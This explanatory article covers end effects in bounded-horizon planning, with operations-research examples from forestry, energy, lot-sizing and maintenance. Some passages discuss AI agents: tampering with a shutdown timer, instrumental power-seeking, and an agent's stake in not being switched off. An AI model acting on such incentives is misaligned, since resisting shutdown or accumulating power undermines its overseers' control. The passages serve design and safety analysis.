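# End effects in agents with bounded planning horizons

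## What is a planning horizon, and how can an agent be given one?

A planning horizon is the span of future time whose consequences a planner counts when choosing what to do. A factory that plans production for the next twelve months has a horizon of a year, and a chess program that searches eight moves ahead has a horizon of eight moves. The people who use a plan usually care about a longer, often endless, problem, called the continuing problem. The factory, for example, will still be there after the twelve months are over. As its last date approaches, a plan that stops short of the continuing problem tends to cease investment, run down stocks and leave out damage that will appear only later. An end effect is a difference of this kind between the finite plan and the best plan for the continuing problem, caused by cutting time off at the horizon.

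Researchers in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning production, stocks and equipment, have dealt with end effects for decades. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems*, a classified bibliography, sorts more than 200 papers on horizons, most of them about inventory, production planning, capacity expansion, machine replacement and warehousing. Horizons have since become relevant to AI as well, because designers can give an agent a goal with an explicit deadline. One motive for doing so is safety, since an agent that gives no weight to anything after Friday would seem to have little use for a plan that takes ten years to produce a benefit. This raises the questions of whether such an agent shows end effects, whether the deadline really limits what it tries to acquire, and whether the standard remedies for end effects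 would make it more useful or more dangerous. The answers depend on some simple formalism.

### Solving a problem backwards from its end

The usual model of planning over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some *state*. The agent picks an *action* and collects a numerical *reward*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the policy from that state onward. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that with a fixed number of steps this total is always finite, so the planner can add up rewards without giving later ones less weight.

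To find the best policy, one starts at the end. Write Vₙ(s) for the value of state s when n steps remain and the agent acts as well as possible. With no steps left there is nothing more to collect, so V₀(s) = 0 for every state. For every larger n:

Qₙ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Vₙ₋₁(s′)]

Vₙ(s) = the largest Qₙ(s, a) over all actions a

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. Q is therefore the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. This is the finite-horizon Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The planner computes V₁ for every state from V₀, then V₂ from V₁, and so on back to the present. The procedure works because, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. Bellman named this the principle of optimality in 1957, and Wu (2023)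 quotes it in lecture slides.

Suppose a workshop has an old machine that earns 4 a day. The manager can run it or close for a day to upgrade it, earning nothing that day and 7 on each day after. The state is "old machine", and only the number of days the manager counts varies.

| Days left | Run the old machine today | Upgrade today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Run |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 7 = 7 | Run |
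| 3 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0 + 7 + 7 = 14 | Upgrade |

The backward recursion takes the second number in each "run" entry from the best total in the row above. An upgrade costs 4 and brings in an extra 3 a day, so it takes two further days to recover its cost. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of course notes, gives a shorter example in which an agent can reach a reward of 5 in one step or 100 in two. The agent should head for the 100 unless it has only one step left.

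So the best action depends on the state and the time remaining, and an agent facing a fixed end needs a policy that changes as the end approaches. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that optimality in the finite-horizon setting requires policies that can vary from stage to stage.

All of this comes from setting V₀(s) = 0, which assumes that the state the agent leaves behind makes no difference. A planner can instead use a terminal value, which is a value placed on the state left at the horizon to represent everything after it. Wu (2022) writes the value function with an extra term for the final state, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes a similar terminal reward.

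### Discounting is not a soft deadline

Many problems have no last step to start from. If rewards keep arriving forever, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both add up to infinity, and the comparison fails. The common remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the planner multiplies a reward for each step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted sum of rewards is finite. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. At γ = 0 the agent is completely myopic and considers only the immediate reward.

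One can also read γ as the probability that the whole process survives each step. The expected remaining life is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 20 steps for γ = 0.95. Researchers call this the effective horizon, a term that can wrongly suggest that a discounting agent is roughly the same as an agent with a deadline 20 steps away.

A deadline at step 20 gives full weight to every reward up to that step and none afterwards, whereas discounting at 0.95 never reduces a reward's weight to zero. The weight is still about 0.36 for a reward 20 steps away and about 0.006 for one 100 steps away. More important, the deadline gets closer with each step, while the effective horizon stays the same distance away. According to MIT's notes, an agent that has survived the latest round has the same expected future lifetime as before. Its best policy is therefore the same in every round.

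In the workshop, running the old machine forever is worth 4/(1 − γ) and upgrading today is worth 7γ/(1 − γ), so upgrading is better when γ exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. A more patient manager, with γ above this threshold, upgrades at once, and a manager with γ below it never does. Neither choice depends on the date, so heavy discounting can make an agent neglect the future but does not make it change its behaviour as a final day approaches.

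Discounting also distorts an agent's decisions by systematically favouring early rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls this discounting bias, and a finite horizon without discounting avoids it. A designer who uses discounting must still choose a time scale. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one.

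The choice of horizon can change an agent's best action even when the environment stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, shows this with a small example in which an agent chooses among three paths. Over five steps, the first path is worth 6 and the others nothing. Over an infinite horizon with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the three are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward should take the third. If the finite horizon is extended to 1,000 steps, the second path becomes best, and if γ is lowered to 0.2 in the infinite-horizon case, the first does.

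### Four kinds of bounded horizon

People speak of a "bounded horizon" in at least four situations, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A planner may truncate a longer problem to make it solvable. For example, a modeller choosing power stations has to end the model at some year, knowing that the electricity system will keep running after it. *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects*, which is aimed particularly at energy planning, assumes such a cutoff and compares ways to reduce the distortion it causes.

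An agent may instead have a time-bounded goal, which gives no weight to anything after a stated deadline. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines such an agent by fixing a lifetime of m steps. The agent adds up utility to step m and "does not care what happens after that (presumably the agent is then retired)". Planning only to step m therefore leaves out nothing the agent values.

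The remark about retirement combines how long an agent runs with how far ahead it plans, but the two can differ. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with a timer that halts it after a set number of steps. Holtman deliberately leaves the timer out of the model the agent uses to plan, so that the agent has no direct incentive to tamper with it. The agent therefore stops on schedule but plans as though it would keep running, toward a goal with no time limit.

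With a rolling horizon, the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans the same number ahead again. Sethi and Sorger, in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*, describe this as common business practice and trace its usefulness largely to the cost of forecasting. A rolling planner never reaches its last day, but it can still be permanently short-sighted. With a rolling window of three days, the workshop manager makes the upgrade on the first morning. With a window of two days, the manager never makes it, because every morning there appear to be two days left, and running the old machine beats upgrading by 8 to 7.

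Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example in which an agent can collect a reward of 1/2 now, wait a step and collect 2/3, or wait again for 3/4, and so on. With a two-step rolling window, the agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. Economists call this time inconsistency because the agent keeps abandoning the plan it has just made. An agent with a fixed deadline is time-consistent, and in this environment it would wait until its last opportunity and then take the reward. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards arranged this way.

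The remaining case is the training episode. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial, error and reward, an episode is the stretch of interaction over which the training process adds up reward. When it ends, the system typically starts afresh. Episodes can vary in length, as conversations with a chatbot do, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists episodic tasks separately from tasks with a fixed number of steps. Episode length describes the period over which reward is counted in training. Whether an agent trained on short episodes ends up with short-term goals is a separate empirical question.

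### An error in the plan, or a mismatch of goals

A truncating planner and an agent with a time-bounded goal can produce exactly the same plan. In the table above, both run the old machine when two days are left. But learning that the workshop will still be open next week gives only the truncating planner a reason to change its plan, because its goal extends past its planning horizon.

If the manager was truncating, the plan is wrong by her own standards, because she wanted the workshop to do well in general and stopped the calculation after two days only for convenience. The zero at the end of the recursion was a useful but false assumption. Once she sees that it leaves out the later days, she will revise the calculation to account for them.

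For an agent whose goal ends in two days, zero is the correct value for anything that happens later. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical treatment of ideal agents, makes the corresponding point that an agent with a known lifetime maximises its expected reward by planning to exactly the end of it. News about next week does not affect the agent's calculation. Neglecting the machine is optimal for the agent, but the principal, the person or body for whom the agent acts, has reason to object because they will still own the workshop.

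In operations research, an end effect is an error in the plan, but in an agent with a time-bounded goal, the same behaviour is a mismatch between the agent's goal and the principal's. This difference matters a good deal when borrowing methods from operations research. Planning errors tend to shrink with effort, since a faster computer or a better forecast allows a longer horizon. Greater capability doesn't tend to reduce the mismatch. If anything, a more capable agent will find the optimal end behaviour more reliably than a clumsy one that upgrades machines out of habit. Adding a terminal value brings the truncating manager's plan closer to what she wanted all along, whereas adding the same term to the time-bounded agent's objective gives it a new goal.

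A rolling horizon can be either an approximation or a deliberate limit. A firm that replans every month is approximating its own longer problem. Holtman also describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, and that limit is intentional. It keeps the agent from developing new capabilities that would take more than N steps to be worth the effort, which makes the agent easier to oversee.

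Holtman's worry about new capabilities concerns power, meaning resources, access or control that help an agent reach many different goals. A login to a large computing cluster would help an agent forecast the weather or design a bridge, and so would not being switched off halfway through. The thesis of instrumental convergence generalises from such cases, holding that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek many of the same intermediate things, including power. Researchers have since formalised versions of it as theorems. Seeking power, like upgrading the workshop's machine, often means giving something up first and gaining from it later, so a deadline seems to remove the reason to do it. But suppose that, with two days left, the principal is tired of worn-out machinery and tells the agent that leaving a new machine behind is worth 2. Upgrading now yields 0 + 7 + 2 = 9,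 against 8 for running the old machine, so the agent upgrades, as the principal hoped, but it now also has a reason to hold a better machine when its goal was supposed to run out.

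## What goes wrong at the end of a truncated plan?

With a terminal value of zero, as in the workshop manager's calculation, the planner counts whatever it still owns at the horizon as worthless and ignores every bill that arrives later. It therefore has reason to sell off stocks and turn down investments that pay back late. Because later bills don't count, it also has reason to skip upkeep and buy equipment that is cheap to install but expensive to run.

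Examples of all four come from forestry, energy, manufacturing and transport. Some of the evidence is indirect, because a modeller who expects a plan to drain a reservoir will usually add a rule against it and publish only the corrected plan. In those cases, the evidence is the rule and the modeller's stated reason for adding it.

### Running down stocks

A forest grows if its owner leaves it alone. Forest Resource Management's *A Basic Harvest Scheduling Model*, a University of Washington teaching text, presents a plan for felling an imaginary 37,000-acre forest over two ten-year periods. The trees are at most 30 years old and stand on two grades of land. For each grade and age group, the planner chooses how many acres to fell in each period and how many to leave. The text sets this up as a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum, such as total profit, subject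 to limits that are also expressed as weighted sums, such as the acres available.

The text calls linear programs "very greedy monsters" and warns that, near the horizon, the solution will fell any stand that yields an immediate profit unless the planner adds a rule to prevent it. The next chapter of Forest Resource Management, *A Profit Maximizing Harvest Scheduling Model*, gives figures for checking this. Wood sells for $25 a cord (128 cubic feet of stacked logs), replanting costs $100 an acre and the interest rate is 4%. The table gives the profit per acre in present value, rounded to the dollar; an uncut stand earns nothing in this plan.

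| Land and present age of trees | Acres | Profit if felled in first decade | Profit if felled in second decade | Age at second-decade felling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer, 0–10 years | 3,000 | −$54 | $74 | 20 |
| Poorer, 11–20 years | 6,000 | $109 | $212 | 30 |
| Poorer, 21–30 years | 9,000 | $313 | $363 | 40 |
| Better, 0–10 years | 8,000 | $7 | $129 | 20 |
| Better, 11–20 years | 4,000 | $191 | $308 | 30 |
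| Better, 21–30 years | 7,000 | $456 | $459 | 40 |

Felling in the second decade is the most profitable choice in every row. With no further rules, the best plan is therefore to cut down the whole forest in that decade. This would produce 915,000 cords, nearly three times the 310,500 that the forest could sustain per decade under good management. The owner would end up with 37,000 acres of five-year-old saplings.

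The truncated plan fells many of these trees too early. For an owner who plans to keep growing timber, the text puts the most profitable felling age at 40 years on the poorer land and 30 on the better land. The plan fells 11,000 acres at age 20, because a 20-year-old tree brings in some money before the horizon and a tree still growing brings in none. It also fells some trees too late. The oldest trees on the better land reach 30 in the first decade, but the plan keeps all 7,000 acres of them for another ten years to gain about $4 an acre, because it assigns no value to starting the next crop sooner.

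The chapter's own plan is more restrained. The harvest can change by at most 15% from one decade to the next, and the trees must have a minimum average age at the end. Even so, the plan cuts 306,911 cords in the first decade and 260,875 in the second, the largest drop allowed. The chapter tells students not to be comfortable with this result. The forest starts with less timber than a well-managed one would hold (375,500 cords against 419,583), so a sensible owner would cut lightly at first and let the stock build up. The chapter identifies the short horizon as the most likely cause and reports that extending it to 40 years changes the solution significantly.

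Energy planners face the same difficulty with stored water. Releasing water through a dam's turbines today saves fuel that a thermal power station would otherwise burn. *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) requires every reservoir in its model to end at its starting level. Without that requirement, the cheapest plan would use up all the water by the end.

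Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, models hydrogen storage in underground salt caverns, which a fully renewable European energy system could fill when wind and sun are plentiful and draw on when they are scarce. The model covers a single year in twelve monthly steps. For most of the year, using more hydrogen now raises the expected cost of the months ahead, which restrains the planner. In the twelfth month the term for future costs is zero, so without a further condition the planner "would empty the storage greedily". But the modelled year stands for a long run of similar years, so hydrogen left at the end of December still has value. The model therefore includes a heavy penalty if the caverns finish below their starting level.

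Lot-sizing is the problem of deciding how many units a factory should make in each production run. In *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling*, Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng (2001) describe zero stock at the end of the planning horizon as a common end effect in lot-sizing models, which can lead to excessive setup costs or shortages in the long run.

A factory that sells 10 units a week can illustrate where the extra setup costs come from. It pays 50 to set up each production run and 1 for every unit it keeps from one week to the next. In the long run, the cheapest policy is to make three weeks' supply at a time. Each run then costs 50 for setup and 30 for storage, or about 26.7 a week. But a planner who looks only two weeks ahead will never make 30 units, because 10 would be left over at the horizon, adding storage costs for no apparent benefit. The factory instead makes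 20 units every two weeks and pays 30 a week, an eighth more than under the cheapest policy. Shortages occur because the plan leaves the warehouse empty at the horizon. If customers keep ordering and the next run takes time to start, deliveries will be late.

A haulage company has to consider where its trucks finish as well as how many it has. Suppose that on the last day of a plan, one load pays 900 and goes to a remote town with no return freight, while another pays 800 and goes to a busy port. The truncated plan selects the load that pays 900, so the next morning the truck is in a town where it has nothing to carry. The plan also won't send an empty truck towards the next day's customers, because it includes the cost of the fuel but not the revenue from those customers.

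Hughes and Powell (1988), in *Mitigating End Effects in the Dynamic Vehicle Allocation Model*, write that fleet models with linear objectives "suffer particularly from end effects". A likely reason is that in a linear model the tenth truck sent to the remote town is worth as much as the first. A small advantage can therefore lead the model to send every truck for which there is a load, just as a few dollars an acre was enough to decide what happened to 7,000 acres of forest.

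### Refusing investments that pay back late

A truncated planner invests too little, as well as drawing too much from its stocks before the horizon. Suppose a machine costs 100, saves 15 a year and lasts 20 years, and ignore discounting. In the continuing problem the machine is always worth having, because it costs 5 a year and saves 15. A planner whose horizon is less than 20 years away counts the whole price but only part of the savings.

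| Years left at purchase | Savings the planner counts | Gain according to the plan | Gain over the machine's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 7 | 105 | 5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90 | −10 | 200 |
| 1 | 15 | −85 | 200 |

A new machine just pays for itself with seven years left but not with six, so the planner won't buy one in the last six years. If the old machine breaks down at the start of that period, the firm goes without one for six years. Each year it gives up 15 in savings and avoids 5 in costs, a net loss of 10, so not replacing the machine costs the firm 60 in total.

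Truncation can also lead the firm to choose a worse investment even when the machine still looks worth buying. Suppose that with ten years left, the firm can afford either the machine or an overhaul of its old equipment, which also costs 100 and saves 20 a year for eight years. Within those ten years, the overhaul gains 60 and the machine 50, so the firm chooses the overhaul. Averaged over their full lives, the overhaul gains 7.5 a year and the machine 10.

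A bias of this kind can also enter plans for adding productive capacity, according to Murphy and Soyster (1986), *End effects in capacity expansion models with finite horizons*. The same reasoning applies to personnel planning. Walker (1995), in *Evaluating End Effects for Linear and Integer Programs Using Infinite-Horizon Linear Programming*, studied a program that the United States Army used to plan enlistments and promotions, and another for scheduling language courses and their instructors. An army pays to recruit and train a soldier years before that soldier can serve as an experienced sergeant. If the years as a sergeant fall after the horizon, a truncated plan includes the cost of recruiting and training the soldier but leaves out most of the benefit.

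Replanting a forest is a similar investment. The forestry text adds $100 an acre for replanting to the cost of every felling, so its planner can't avoid the expense. A planner free to choose wouldn't replant, because trees planted in year 15 are still saplings when the plan stops in year 20.

### Preferring what is cheap now and costly later

Sometimes a planner has to invest, and truncation then affects which option it chooses. Suppose a country needs more electricity and can build either a gas plant or a wind farm with the same output. The gas plant costs 20 to build and 8 a year to run, while the wind farm costs 150 to build and 1 a year to run. Both last 25 years, over which the gas plant costs 220 and the wind farm 175. With only ten years left before the horizon, the planner calculates a cost of 100 for gas and 160 for wind, so it chooses gas. The country then runs the gas plant for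 another 15 years at a cost of 120, which the plan omitted. With these figures, the planner chooses gas whenever 18 years or fewer remain.

This is the main distortion described in *Optimising for the long game*, a systematic review of national and international energy planning by Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025). The studies reviewed use optimisation models to work out which power stations and other equipment to build over several decades. If such a model stops at its last year, it counts the full construction cost of a late investment but only a few years of use. This favours natural gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, and stopgaps such as fitting carbon capture to existing plants. It counts against wind and solar power, where most of the expense comes at the start, and against hydropower, because a dam would keep working for many years after the cutoff.

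A planner can reduce the problem by running the model past the year of interest and ignoring the extra years. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues began with 330 publications, of which 181 used a single model and described its dimensions in enough detail to analyse. Only 15 of those, about 8%, reported extending the horizon beyond the target year. Many studies stop at a year that features in climate policy, most often 2050. The typical horizon has shortened by an estimated 1.1 years or so with each year of publication, although the confidence interval reaches zero. Some shortening would be expected if modellers keep the same end date while their start dates move forward.

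The count shows that extending the horizon is either uncommon or rarely reported. It doesn't show that the other 166 studies reached wrong conclusions. Some of them may have extended the horizon without mentioning it. Many modelling packages also give late investments a salvage value or spread their cost over time, which reduces end effects without removing them. A study that ends in 2050 may draw its main conclusions about 2030, where the cutoff has less influence. The review examined how researchers set up their models and explicitly did not assess the quality of the studies.

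Measuring the bias in a particular study requires rerunning its model with a longer horizon and seeing which investments change. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues found few energy studies that evaluate end effects in a similar way, and Walker had made much the same complaint about operations research 30 years earlier. So the size of the bias in most published energy plans is unknown, although its direction is fairly well established, at least for plain truncation.

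### Neglecting upkeep

Maintenance is an investment in equipment the planner already has, so a nearby horizon makes it less attractive too. But neglect near an end isn't always a mistake, as in the case of wind turbines. In *Mathematical optimization models for long-term maintenance scheduling of wind power systems*, Yu and Strömberg (2021) plan the replacement of four major parts (rotor, main bearing, gearbox and generator) in a farm of ten turbines with a life of 20 years. Replacing a gearbox costs $38,000 before it fails and $202,000 afterward, when the turbine also stands idle for a month.

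In one simulated history, a gearbox breaks in month 235 of 240. The turbine earns between $15,000 and $30,000 a month, so even if the repair were instant, the remaining months could bring in at most $150,000. Yu and Strömberg conclude that the operator should leave the gearbox broken. This is neglect, but it isn't an end effect, because the turbine's life actually ends in month 240 and the neglect can't harm any later operation.

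The situation changes when the planner's responsibility ends before the turbine's life does. Yu and Strömberg consider a maintenance company with a ten-year contract, under which it pays for every failure up to month 120 and for none afterwards. The company spends least by replacing all four parts in months 42 and 85. If nothing breaks after that, the owner gets back turbines with 35-month-old parts. The gearbox is then nearly due for another replacement, since its cheapest interval between planned replacements is 38 months. When Yu and Strömberg double the cost of planned replacements, the company makes only one, in month 66, and the parts are 54 months old when the contract ends.

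They also work out a schedule for a planner who remains responsible after month 120. Here the model adds a charge for old parts at the end of the ten years, to reflect the failures they are likely to cause later. The planner then replaces the parts in months 39, 78 and 120, so the turbines begin their second decade with new ones. In the shorter arrangement, the maintenance company plans correctly for the period it is responsible for, as an agent with a time-bounded goal does, and the owner pays the extra cost of being left with older parts.

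Public authorities have had a similar problem with real contracts. Under Britain's private finance initiative, companies build and run roads, hospitals and schools on long contracts, and usually hand them over to the public sector when the contracts expire. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020), four of the nine surveyed authorities that had taken over such assets at expiry were not satisfied with their condition. Another 72 contracts in England, covering assets worth an estimated £3.9 billion, were due to end within seven years. The office warned that authorities could get important infrastructure back in an unsatisfactory state unless they took a more consistent and strategic approach.

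Nine authorities are a small sample, and their dissatisfaction alone doesn't show why the buildings and roads were in poor condition. The contractors may have cut back on maintenance because their contracts were about to end. They may instead have maintained the assets badly from the start, or met a contract standard that was too low. Maintenance records from the middle and end of the same contracts would help distinguish these explanations, since only under the first would we expect spending to fall as the handover approached.

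## How far back from the end does the distortion reach?

Most planners carry out the first part of a plan and then revise it, so mistakes in the last year do no harm if the first year's instructions are right. The forest plan in the previous section got the first decade wrong, because a cutoff at the end of the second decade kept 7,000 acres of mature trees standing through the first. Whether the end distorts the first decisions depends on how quickly its influence fades towards the present. In some problems the influence vanishes completely at a known distance from the end. The forecast horizon is the number of future periods a planner must know to determine the first decision, whatever happens later.

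### A case where later demand can't matter

Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin published the classic result in 1958, in *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*. In their model, a factory must meet known demand for one product. Demand, setup costs and storage costs can all vary over time.

The factory from the previous section pays 50 to set up a production run and 1 to store a unit for a week. Suppose customers want 10 units in each of the first three weeks and 40 in the fourth. The table shows the cheapest four-week plan for each possible date of the last run.

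| Last run | Production | Setup | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 70 in week 1 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Week 2 | 10 in week 1, 60 in week 2 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Week 3 | 20 in week 1, 50 in week 3 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Week 4 | 30 in week 1, 40 in week 4 | 100 | 30 | 130 |

The best plan starts a new run in week 4. Under the planning horizon theorem, if the cheapest plan for the first t periods starts a run in period t, its decisions for the earlier periods remain optimal whatever demand follows. So the factory should make 30 units now, whatever customers order in week 5 or later. Wagner (2004), in *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"*, describes a 50-period problem in which the best plan for the first five periods alone places an order in period 5. The planner can then settle the first four periods without any data on the last 45.

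The theorem holds because there is always a cheapest plan that carries no stock into a week with a production run, since the factory could make those units in the new run and save the storage cost. Each run therefore starts a separate problem. Suppose customers want 100 units in week 5. Storing them costs 100 if they come from a run in week 4, 200 from week 3 and 400 from week 1, so later demand can only add to week 4's advantage. If the factory starts another run in week 5 instead, the first four weeks cost what they did in the table, and week 4 is still the cheapest choice. The argument assumes that the cost of making a unit never rises by more than the cost of storing one. If it did, an earlier run might be cheaper.

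If demand in week 4 had also been 10, the cheapest plan would have made all 40 units in week 1, and the planner would have had to look further ahead, though not indefinitely. For a discounted version of the model in which demand starts out constant, *Forecast Horizons in the Discounted Dynamic Lot Size Model* proves that the shortest forecast horizon is at most m(m + 1) periods, where m is the number of periods of demand that an ideal production run covers. This factory's ideal run covers about 3.2 weeks of demand, so the limit is roughly 13 weeks.

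Typical forecast horizons are much shorter than that worst case. In *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure*, Federgruen and Tzur generated 435 lot-sizing problems with randomly varying demand and costs and computed the shortest forecast horizon for each. Their main set had 25 problem types. The median forecast horizon contained two orders for 20 of these types and three for the other five, counting the order in the first period. The medians ranged from 3 to 27 periods.

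Steadier data made the forecast horizon longer. With setup costs averaging about 500, the median horizon was 19 periods when those costs ranged from 1 to 1,000, and 34 when they stayed between 475 and 525. Federgruen and Tzur explain that when conditions vary a lot, some period usually stands out as a good time to order, whatever comes later. When every period looks alike, small differences far in the future can shift the whole schedule.

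These were artificial problems with a single product and no limit on production capacity. Even for one product, Federgruen and Tzur knew of no exact procedure for finding forecast horizons when capacity is limited, so we can infer little from their result about a reservoir or an electricity system.

Other problems have forecast horizons for different reasons. Smith and Zhang (1998), in *Infinite Horizon Production Planning in Time-varying Systems*, study factories where each extra unit costs at least as much to make as the one before, for example because of overtime. The planner needs to look ahead only as far as holding stock could save money. If an extra unit always costs between 10 and 15 to make and storing it costs 1 a day, making it more than five days early saves nothing, so demand beyond that can't affect today's production. In their examples, the forecast horizon is between 1 and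 20 days. They also prove that extending the horizon never reduces today's best output, so a plan that stops too soon may make too little today but never too much. *Planning Horizon Procedures for Machine Replacement Models* establishes forecast horizons for replacing machines when technology improves steadily.

### When no forecast horizon exists

When two choices are tied, even very distant events can determine which is better. *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues, 2005) describes an owner who receives one offer for an asset each period and pays a holding cost after rejecting it. Suppose offers of 1 and 2 are equally likely, the holding cost is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.8. An owner offered 1 can accept it or hold out for 2. Holding out is worth −0.2 + 0.8 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) =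 1, the same as accepting. A slight fall in the holding cost from period 1,000 onwards would make holding out better than taking any offer, and a slight rise would make it worse. An owner whose forecast stops at period 999 therefore cannot tell which rule is better.

Such ties occur only by numerical coincidence. If the planner has finitely many actions, discounts later rewards and has a unique best first action, then every sufficiently long plan starts with that action. *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons* proves that for problems whose best plan eventually repeats in a cycle, the best plan is unique at almost all interest rates. A tie also does little damage, because the options are worth nearly the same and a distant change, once discounted, has little effect on the difference between them.

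In practice, it is hard to know when a plan is long enough. *Discovery of Optimal Solution Horizons in Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Neustroev, de Weerdt and Verzijlbergh, 2019) improves on a test that treats everything after the cutoff as an unknown number within known limits. A program searches within those limits for values that would change the best first action. If it finds none, nothing after the cutoff can change that action. Otherwise, the planner extends the plan and tries again. In the paper's tests on replacing worn equipment, the method always found the right first action, but it had to look further ahead when the equipment had more possible levels of wear.

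### What discounting guarantees

Discounting gives a guarantee that needs almost no knowledge of the problem. Suppose every step yields a reward between 0 and r, and the planner ignores everything after N steps. The most that those later steps could be worth is

γᴺr + γᴺ⁺¹r + γᴺ⁺²r + … = γᴺr/(1 − γ)

The plan can't lose more than this, because no other plan does better over the first N steps. Another plan can do better overall only through what comes later.

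With r = 1 and γ = 0.95, an endless stream of rewards is worth at most 20. Keeping the loss below 1% of that, or 0.2, requires 0.95ᴺ < 0.01. This holds when N is greater than ln 0.01/ln 0.95, or about 89.8, so 90 steps are enough. With γ = 0.99, the same 1% takes 459 steps.

This is a worst-case figure, and many problems need far less. In the workshop from the first section, a manager with γ = 0.95 who looks three days ahead already makes the right choice, because upgrading is worth 12.97 over those days and running the old machine is worth 11.41.

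A stock that the owner can use up shows how the effect of an end fades when the decision is a matter of degree. Suppose that using an amount c in one period gives a value of log c. Each doubling of use then adds the same value, so the owner would rather spread the stock out than use it all at once. A little more use today adds value at a rate of 1/c, and a little more use next period, c′, adds γ/c′ after discounting. In the best plan these are equal, so use falls by a factor of γ each period. If n periods remain, the amounts c, γc, γ²c and so on must add up to the whole stock, and the best share to use now is

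(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ)

| Periods left | Share used now, γ = 0.95 | Share used now, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| No end | 5% | 1% |

With 50 periods left, the less patient owner (γ = 0.95) uses only a slightly larger share of the stock than it would with no end, but the more patient owner (γ = 0.99) uses two and a half times as much. The excess falls below 10% only when at least 47 periods remain for the less patient owner and 239 for the more patient one. The end affects a patient owner from further away because that owner has more reason to save for the periods that the cutoff removes. The shares stay the same if the unused stock grows at a fixed rate, as savings do.

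Strictly speaking, this problem has no forecast horizon, even though its best plan is unique. The owner can choose any fraction of the stock, and as a finite horizon lengthens, the share approaches 5% or 1% but never reaches it.

This assumes that the planner knows when the end will be. If the date is uncertain, the average date can be a poor basis for planning. Iida and Mori (1996), in *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon*, calculated how much stock a seller should order when the product may be discontinued. When the date was only moderately uncertain, a longer expected life led to a larger first order. But when the standard deviation of the product's life equalled its mean, the best first order was 5 units at every mean they tried. The order stayed small because the product might be discontinued early. In their set-up, a mean of 50 periods with that much spread implies roughly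 even chances that the product disappears almost at once or lasts about 100 periods.

### Long plans that change course only near the end

In some long plans, the planner moves to a good steady state, stays there for most of the time, and leaves it shortly before the end. The economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors compared this to a long car journey, on which it is worth driving out of one's way to reach a turnpike (a toll motorway) and leaving it only near the destination. Results of this kind are now called turnpike theorems.

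Suppose that y tonnes of fish left in a fishery grow by y(1 − y/100) tonnes over the following year. Growth is greatest, at 25 tonnes, when the fleet leaves 50 tonnes. If the fishery starts with 75 tonnes and the planner wants the largest total catch, without discounting, the best plan takes 25 tonnes every year until the last and then takes all 75. The end distorts only the final year, whether the plan covers five years or 50.

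The distortion starts earlier when a planner can deplete a resource only slowly. If the fleet can catch at most 35 tonnes a year, for example, it can't catch all the fish in one season. The best plan then starts overfishing four years before the end, with catches of about 32, 35, 35 and 35 tonnes.

Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a general version for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, meaning costs that rise with the square of the distance from some target. If the plan lasts for a time T, then at time t its distance from the steady state is at most

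C × D × (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

D measures how far the required starting and final states are from the steady state. C and ν are positive constants that depend on the system but not on T. The first exponential shrinks over the course of the plan, while the second grows. If ν is 0.5 per year, the second exponential equals 1 at the end, about 0.08 five years earlier and about 0.007 ten years earlier, whether the plan lasts 30 years or 300.

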